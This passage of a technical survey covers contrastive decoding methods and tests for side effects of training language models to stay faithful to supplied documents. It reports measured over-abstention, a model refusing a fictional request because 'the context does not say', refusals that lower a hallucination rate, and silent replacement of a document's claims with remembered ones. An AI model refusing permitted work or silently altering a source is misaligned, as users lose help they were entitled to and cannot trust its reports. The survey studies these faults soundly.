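which is high when the model is unsure. If two tokens have probabilities of 55% and 45%, $\alpha_t$ is 0.69. In the worked example, that would raise the share of "antibiotics" to 89% instead of 68%. If the split is 95% to 5%, $\alpha_t$ is only 0.20. This protects confident correct answers, but it also leaves confident errors mostly alone.

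*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) spreads attention evenly in chosen heads instead of removing it. Each position gives equal weight to itself and all earlier positions, so the heads still pass on information but no longer select it. The method chooses heads separately for each task by measuring how sensitive the model's loss is to each head, once on right answers and once on wrong ones, which requires labelled examples. The stated aim is to find heads that matter for right answers and not for wrong ones. However, the published formula amounts to $(1-s)$ times the sensitivity on right answers plus $s$ times the sensitivity on wrong answers, so any positive $s$ favours heads that matter for wrong answers.

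Both papers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and included context-aware decoding. The table shows accuracy on NQ-Swap and FactKB scores on BBC summaries.

| Study and test | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoRe, NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 |
| DeCoRe, summaries | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| HICD, NQ-Swap | 58.7 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| HICD, summaries | 46.5 | 63.2 | 62.4 |

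Neither method clearly beats removing the context, as context-aware decoding does, and removing it requires no search for attention heads. DeCoRe did better on questions with an unaltered document (70.7%, against 69.8% for context-aware decoding and 69.7% for ordinary decoding). It also works when the prompt has no separate context to remove. On the altered phrases of MemoTrap, it raised accuracy from 65.9% to 74.1%.

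The best number of heads to mask depends on the task. As Gema and colleagues masked more heads, DeCoRe's scores tended to rise on summaries and MemoTrap but fall on questions that came with documents, including NQ-Swap. The scores that fell still stayed above those of ordinary decoding. The fall is surprising because retrieval heads are supposed to help the model answer from a document. Perhaps masking the first few heads already removes the answer, and masking more mainly adds general damage to the worse prediction.

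The same two papers also tested factual questions without a context, and the results suggest that better use of a context doesn't guarantee better recall of facts. With DeCoRe, the 8B model's accuracy on three sets of such questions changed by less than 0.3 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, DeCoRe raised the share of the 8B model's answers that were both true and informative from 44.6% to 53.0%, but lowered the 70B model's share from 66.5% to 49.1%. HICD lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy at ranking the best answer first on TruthfulQA from 28.5% to 24.0%, but improved a second measure on the same questions.

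### A separate model trained to be wrong

In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a second model to supply the worse prediction. They used 9,196 sentences with known correct answers and changed the loss on the answer words. Their formula multiplies the ordinary loss on the correct words by a small constant, 0.05 in the best run, although the paper describes this as penalising those words. Going by the formula, the second model learns to write the rest of the sentence normally and learns very little about the answer. They also stopped later words from attending to the answer during training, so that a wrong answer does less damage to the text after it.

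The decoding formula subtracts $\beta$ times the worse logit from the better one, without the factor of $1+\alpha$. Apart from a change in how random the sampling is, $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.17, while the $\beta$ of 1 used for TruthfulQA gives a stronger contrast than any finite $\alpha$. A contrast that strong needs a limit on which tokens can be chosen. Without the limit, the average score on TruthfulQA fell from 53.2 to 51.7, still above the 40.1 for ordinary decoding.

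In DHI's other test, the accuracy of biographies written from memory rose from 63.8% to 68.1%. Neither test supplies a document, so the results measure factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a source. A model that has learned to avoid true answers may not make the same errors as a model that is given a record.

### Using the [NEG] token

RHIO's training already provides a way to produce unfaithful predictions. Its decoding step uses the prediction after [POS] as the better one and the prediction after [NEG] as the worse one, with the same documents in both contexts.

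This step raised the average support score on GroundBench by just over two points for the 7B model and just over three for the 13B model. Huang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and found 0.2 best. Context-aware decoding did only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on having taught the model realistic errors. The small difference is a weak reason to train with [NEG] for the decoding step alone. The training itself produced a larger gain, which is the stronger reason to do it.

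Some of the gain may come from sampling less randomly. If the worse prediction gives two tokens the same logit, the rule with $\alpha = 0.2$ multiplies the gap between their logits in the better prediction by 1.2, which has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.83. RHIO samples at a temperature of 1, so a run at a lower temperature without contrast would be a useful control. This control gained only 0.2 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it could gain more on long answers, where random sampling has many more chances to introduce an error.

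The decoding step lowered the 13B model's claim recall but raised the overlap between that model's answers and the reference answers on CLAPNQ from 37.74 to 41.14.

### After fine-tuning on a narrow task

Once a model has learned to turn tables into text, it may make few errors that contrasting predictions can correct. Duong and colleagues added context-aware decoding to fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models and compared it with SCOPE, their preference training method. The first four rows use an entailment-based score, and the last two use AlignScore.

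| Task | Fine-tuning only | With context-aware decoding | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tables (ToTTo) | 46.42 | 46.33 | 51.88 |
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 92.62 | 92.74 | 94.64 |
| Questions about tables (FeTaQA) | 39.06 | 39.67 | 42.97 |
| Linked facts (WebNLG) | 79.36 | 79.62 | 83.42 |
| BBC articles | 56.25 | 57.58 | 65.10 |
| Medical papers | 46.89 | 52.68 | 58.17 |

GPT-4 judged 93% of the ToTTo descriptions equally faithful with and without the contrast, so the automatic measure is probably not the only reason the scores stayed flat. The largest gain on tables was 2.5 points, for the 13B model on WebNLG. Medical papers are the clear exception, with a gain of nearly six points, about half of SCOPE's gain.

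Duong and colleagues suspect that context-aware decoding suits general summarization better than tasks that need heavy adaptation. Alternatively, a fine-tuned model may already give the names and numbers in a table such a high probability that increasing it further changes few of the words the model writes.

### Documents that disagree

The methods so far treat the context as one block, so they can't help when two retrieved documents give different answers. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the documents with each other.

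Before writing, the model judges whether each document contains enough information to answer the question, and the probability of "yes" becomes the document's first score. At every token, the model also makes a separate prediction from each document, which gets a second score that is higher when the prediction is more certain. The method adds the two scores and takes the documents with the highest and lowest totals, $i^+$ and $i^-$. It then adjusts the prediction made from all the documents together:

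$$z = z^{\text{all}} + \epsilon\,\big(z^{i^+} - z^{i^-}\big).$$

The strength $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two totals, capped at 1. For example, if the totals are 1.5 and 0.8, $\epsilon$ is 0.7.

To test this, Li and colleagues built DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented company facts, such as a supermarket's current rate of food waste. In the smaller version, each question comes with five documents: one correct, one with a wrong figure, one with an outdated figure and two that don't answer the question. Qwen3.5-9B got 17.8% right with both ordinary and context-aware decoding, and 21.5% with the new method. With ten documents per question, the new method raised its accuracy from 10.6% to 13.0%. Gains on ordinary question sets were often below one point.

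Results on DRQA do improve, but from a very low level. Three of the five documents offer an answer, so choosing among those three at random would be right a third of the time. The first score doesn't distinguish between the three, because an outdated document also appears to contain enough information. The contrast probably helps mostly by reducing the influence of irrelevant documents. Certainty is an even less reliable guide. When Li and colleagues used only the second score, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 10.4%, slightly below ordinary decoding.

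Part of the context also supports an answer taken from the outdated document, so choosing the current figure requires judging the sources. Dates or approval records may help with this more than a decoding rule. In DRQA, the model does not see the documents' date labels, although some of the texts mention a date.

### What the second prediction costs

Every method here needs at least one extra prediction per token. Context-aware decoding adds the least work because its second prompt omits the document. DeCoRe and HICD have to process the whole context again with the altered heads. RHIO can avoid this if the control token comes after the documents, because the model then processes the documents identically for both predictions. Sampling with Lee and colleagues' three prompts took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. The method for conflicting documents needs one prediction per document plus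 one for the full set, or six predictions per token for five documents.

The developer also needs access to the model's logits, which rules out services that return only text. Contrast adds computation to every answer, whereas training is a large one-time effort. Contrast therefore best suits a model that the developer can run but not retrain, or a quick test of whether stored knowledge is causing the errors. Such a test should include documents that agree with what the model already knows, because contrast is most likely to make a correct answer wrong in those cases.

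## Testing the trained model and finding what the training cost

Developers usually choose a training method and its settings by a support checker's score. That score can rise while the model gets worse at something the checker does not measure, such as declining when it should or following formatting instructions. The four tests below check for the most likely kinds of damage. Each should also be run on the model from before training, because many of these faults are common in models without faithfulness training.

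### The same question with and without the evidence

The first test is to ask the model the same question twice and change only the context. With the patient's record as the context, the question could be which treatment he received. The model should answer "antibiotics" when it has the full record and decline to answer when the treatment has been deleted. If it still answers "antibiotics" after the deletion, it is guessing from the diagnosis.

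Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on such pairs with reinforcement learning, also built PFaithBench (October 2026), a benchmark of 3,344 pairs. For 1,000 questions that need several Wikipedia passages and 762 that need only one, they built the pairs as they had for training. For another 791 questions, a language model removed the answer from both a true document and a deliberately false one, which gives two pairs per question.

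Two students read the rewritten passages and rejected 24% of the single passages and 21% of the other documents, because the new version did not clearly lack the evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not check their training pairs, so some of those rewrites probably taught the model to decline questions it could have answered. Anyone who builds similar pairs should check them by hand.

Write $y^+$ for the response with sufficient context and $y^-$ for the response without it. A judge model compares each response with the known answer and labels it correct, wrong or declined. The main measures are

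$$\text{over-answering} = P(y^- \text{ is correct or wrong}), \qquad \text{over-abstention} = P(y^+ \text{ declines}),$$

$$\text{leakage} = P(y^- \text{ is correct}).$$

Leakage is meant to measure how often a model answers from stored knowledge. It averaged 14.7% for the Llama models, which over-answered 36.4% of the time, so about 60% of their unsupported answers were also wrong by the benchmark's standard. The measure is rough. When a document is false, the benchmark counts the false answer as correct, so a model that remembers the truth is marked wrong and adds nothing to leakage. Luck can also inflate leakage, because some questions ask the model to compare two things and it can guess the right answer.

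The benchmark covers 27 models. Zhang and colleagues count 39 because 12 of them were tested both with and without their built-in reasoning mode. The table shows average results for some of them, in percent. "Right decisions" is the share of questions that the model answered with enough context and declined without it. "Both right" also requires the answer to be correct.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Right decisions | Both right |
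|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8 | 8.1 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 56.4 | 4.0 | 40.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 | 5.6 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 74.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 69.9 | 57.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |

By these averages, 34 of the 39 models over-answer more than they over-abstain, even though the prompt included instructions to use only the context and write "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Zhang and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on questions with known answers may be a cause, because it often treats a refusal as a wrong answer.

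Turning on built-in reasoning raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 models that have the option. Qwen3.5-9B was the clear exception. The prompt asked every model to explain its steps before answering, so these figures compare built-in reasoning with ordinary written reasoning, not with no reasoning. A developer can't predict from a model's family or size whether built-in reasoning will raise or lower over-answering, and should test with the setting that users will get.

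Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo-3-7B make the right decision equally often, at 41.7%, but they have opposite faults. The first answers more than half of the questions it should decline, and the second declines almost half of the questions it should answer. The score hides this because it adds the two faults together:

$$\text{right decisions} = 1 - \text{over-answering} - \text{over-abstention} + \text{both faults on one question}.$$

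This is 100 − 56.6 − 2.1 + 0.4 = 41.7 for Qwen3.6-27B and 100 − 12.2 − 48.4 + 2.3 = 41.7 for Olmo-3-7B. Testing only one kind of context is even worse. Qwen3.6-27B looks far better if the test includes only sufficient context, with 81.4% correct answers against Olmo-3-7B's 37.9%, while Olmo-3-7B looks far better if it includes only insufficient context, with 87.8% correct refusals against 43.4%.

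A fall in over-answering after faithfulness training counts as an improvement only if over-abstention has not risen by as much. The share of questions with both responses right is a good summary if the two error rates appear beside it. With 300 pairs, each rate is accurate to within about 6 points.

PFaithBench uses short answers, and its judge accepts a correct answer that comes with "harmless extra explanation", which could include an unsupported detail. The test can therefore supplement a statement-by-statement check of longer outputs but not replace it.

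### Ordinary instructions

Training a model to work from supplied documents can make it worse at requests that don't involve documents. In 2024, *Dancing in Chains* measured this with Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer search questions, write longer answers and summarize news, all with supplied text, and had GPT-4 rate its responses to open-ended requests. The average rating fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

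The rating fell partly because responses became shorter after training on data in which answers to the search questions average only six tokens. On one set of requests, the rating fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among responses whose length had barely changed, so about three fifths of the fall remained after controlling for length.

The main remedy was to mix ordinary instructions into the training data. The researchers then added a step called RESET. The model trained on the mixed data writes several answers to each training example, using different sampling settings, and automatic judges score them for the quality that matters for that example. The model then trains briefly on the best answers. The table shows the results for the version trained on 2,000 such answers.

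| Training of Vicuna-7B | Following instructions | Support, sentences and summaries | Support, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Context tasks only | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Context tasks and instructions | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| The same, then RESET | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Mixing the data recovered most of the instruction score with almost no loss of faithfulness. RESET improved faithfulness further, but that gain is harder to interpret because the training answers were selected using the same measures as the scores in the table.

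Zhang and colleagues more recently tested their models on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words. Of 24 trained versions of three models, 22 scored higher than before training, and the largest drop was 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses may do less damage than supervised training on six-token answers, although the two studies also differ in their models and measures.

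A good IFEval score does not rule out other damage. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on questions without sufficient context, never got both responses in a pair right, but its IFEval score rose from 76.9 to 78.8. The training may also have affected general knowledge, even though Zhang and colleagues conclude that general capabilities held up. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that supplies no document, Qwen3-4B scored 34.9 before training, 30.9 after training only on questions it should decline, and 35.7 after training only on questions it should answer. The two Llama models' scores moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. A possible explanation is that a model that has learned to decline also declines some questions that never came with a document. But Qwen's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a much smaller set of science questions, moved the opposite way, so someone would have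 to read the responses to check this explanation.

Other methods can still do serious damage, as SCOPE did to Llama-3-8B's ability to follow layered instructions in the retest described earlier.

The wording of the training prompts may help prevent such conflicts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that a model stayed closely grounded when its training instructions required strict use of the supplied claims, and that preference training strengthened the effect. Under such instructions, a model that keeps to the context is also doing what it was told. A developer could include the strict rule in context tasks and leave it out of other tasks, then test the model both ways. Given the rule and the patient's record, the model should not name amoxicillin. It should be free to name any drug when asked, without the rule, for a short story about a patient with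 pneumonia. If it refused because "the context does not say," the training would have spread too far.

### Quoting and leaving things out

The short-answer column in the last table shows how a faithfulness score can reward copying. An answer gets full marks if all of it appears word for word in the context. A model would score 1.0 for copying the wrong name but could score 0 for giving the right name in a sentence of its own. Vicuna's initial score of 0.10 is therefore partly due to the format of its answers.

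Even with a good checker, a model's support score can improve while its output leaves out more key points. Suppose a document has 12 key points. Before training, a model writes ten statements about it. Eight are supported, and each of those eight conveys a different key point. After training, the model omits the two unsupported statements, but also three of the supported ones. Its support score rises from 80% to 100%, but its coverage of the key points falls from 67% to 42%.

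To check whether training has made a model leave out supported points, one can list the key points of each context before reading any outputs, then count how many each output conveys. The list should come from the context and not from a reference answer, so that the model loses no credit for leaving out a detail the context doesn't support. If support rises and coverage stays level, the training has worked. If coverage falls, comparing outputs of similar length from before and after training, as *Dancing in Chains* does, can help show whether the model is leaving out minor points because it writes less or avoiding points that are hard to state correctly.

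Refusals can distort a score in the same way. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, runs a public leaderboard on which models summarize more than 7,700 articles. It computes the hallucination rate only over the articles a model agrees to summarize. Suppose a tenth of the articles are hard, and a model hallucinates on half of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Its rate is 9.5%, but if it refuses all the hard articles, the rate drops to 5%. Vectara therefore also reports how many articles each model summarized, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95%.

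The leaderboard's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which prevents a model from copying out the whole text, but it sets no minimum length. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries, which can reveal very short ones, but length is a poor substitute for counting the key points each summary covers.

The coverage and density measures from the Copy-Paste study show whether the model copies longer fragments than it did before training. Whether that is harmful depends on the task. A direct test is to request something that copying can't provide, such as an answer in a different language from the document or an explanation for a ten-year-old. If the model's answers remain complete on ordinary requests but become far less complete on these, it has learned to copy the document more than to use it. Calculations are another check, since accuracy on DROP fell sharply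 in the earlier experiment that rewarded support verdicts.

### False and outdated documents

If a document is false, an answer faithful to it is also false. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that when a user wants an answer drawn from a document, the model should follow the document even if it contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

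PFaithBench shows how far models are from this. Models are given the same 791 questions about true and false documents, with the same instruction to use only the context. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response when the document contained an answer. The last column covers the remaining responses.

| Model | True document: its answer | True document: declined | False document: its answer | False document: declined | False document: another answer |
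|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.4 | 6.5 | 34.5 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.5 | 8.9 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 13.9 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 87.1 | 8.1 | 52.3 | 15.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 89.6 | 3.3 | 54.2 | 4.1 | 41.7 |

Qwen3.6-27B followed false documents 54.2% of the time, the highest rate among all 39 models. When the document was true, these models gave a different answer only 3% to 7% of the time, so when it was false, many of the answers that differed from it were probably true ones from memory. The three labels don't distinguish a model that openly disagrees with the document from one that replaces its claim without comment, a difference that matters a great deal to the reader. Qwen3-8B more often declines, which is unhelpful but at least sends the reader back to the document.

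The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested different ways of expressing a belief, varying features such as how certain the speaker sounds and what evidence they give. Instruction-tuned models were generally no more likely than base models to follow a context that contradicted their memory, and often less likely. But the effect of tuning depended on the wording, and in a one-billion-parameter Llama model it went in opposite directions for expressions of certainty and expressions of evidence. In several model families, wording also made more difference in larger models. A test set in which every false document sounds equally confident could therefore be misleading, so test sets should also include hedged claims and claims with a named source.

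The case for reporting what the document states is strongest when the document itself is the subject. A lawyer summarizing a witness statement needs the witness's account, including the parts that are wrong. The document may also be newer than the model's training data, as in the earlier example about Argentina's World Cup wins. A silent correction helps only if the model's memory is right and the document is wrong, and the reader can't tell when that is so.

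A model has the most reason to correct a document when the reader is likely to act on the answer. A parent who asks how a baby should sleep needs to know that the leaflet's advice to put the baby on its stomach is dangerous, even if the question was only about the leaflet. An old document can be just as harmful even if it was correct when it was written.

An answer can serve both readers by attributing the advice to the leaflet and adding a separate, visible warning. If the document has a date, the answer should give it, because a reader who sees "according to the 1985 leaflet" can tell that the advice may be out of date, even if the model has no information that it has changed.

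A prompt could include instructions to attribute claims to the document and to put any disagreement in a separate note marked as outside knowledge. PFaithBench's prompt includes neither instruction, so its results don't show how well they would work. Prompts that forbid commentary can remove useful disclaimers, as one did in the FaithConflict experiments.

A support checker will flag the warning about infant sleep because the leaflet doesn't contain it, so the developer should remove marked notes before checking support and check the notes for truth separately. The test should also count silent substitutions as a separate category, and include both documents that are wrong and correct documents that contradict the model's outdated memory. If a trained model "corrects" both kinds, it is following its memory rather than detecting errors.

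### How leading models compare

Public benchmarks give a baseline for these tests. One is FACTS Grounding, in which models write long responses from a supplied document. Its original version disqualified responses that did not fulfil the user's request, then checked whether the document supported everything in the remaining responses, so a brief, evasive answer could not pass. Google DeepMind (2025) released the second version in December 2025. Kaggle, which Google also owns, holds some of the questions privately and runs the tests.

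The table gives each model's grounding score from the paper *The FACTS Leaderboard* next to its accuracy on factual questions asked without a document. The grounding scores have a margin of error of about 2 points, or 3.3 for Claude.

| Model | Grounding | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
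| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 led with 76.2% by March 2026. OpenAI's scores more than doubled between o3 and GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, so the figures show progress up to that date and not a current ranking.

A model with more stored knowledge is not necessarily better grounded. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on stored knowledge but 5 points lower on grounding, a difference too large to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on grounding, though it scored less than half as high on stored knowledge. The overall FACTS score averages grounding with stored knowledge, search and questions about images, so it is a poor guide for choosing a model to summarize documents.

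A smaller model also did best in Vectara's results from late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%. These rates come from a single automatic detector, and the leaderboard does not measure how much of each article a summary covers. A small model could score well by staying close to the article's wording, so a developer would need the tests for quoting and omission to tell whether its summaries are useful.
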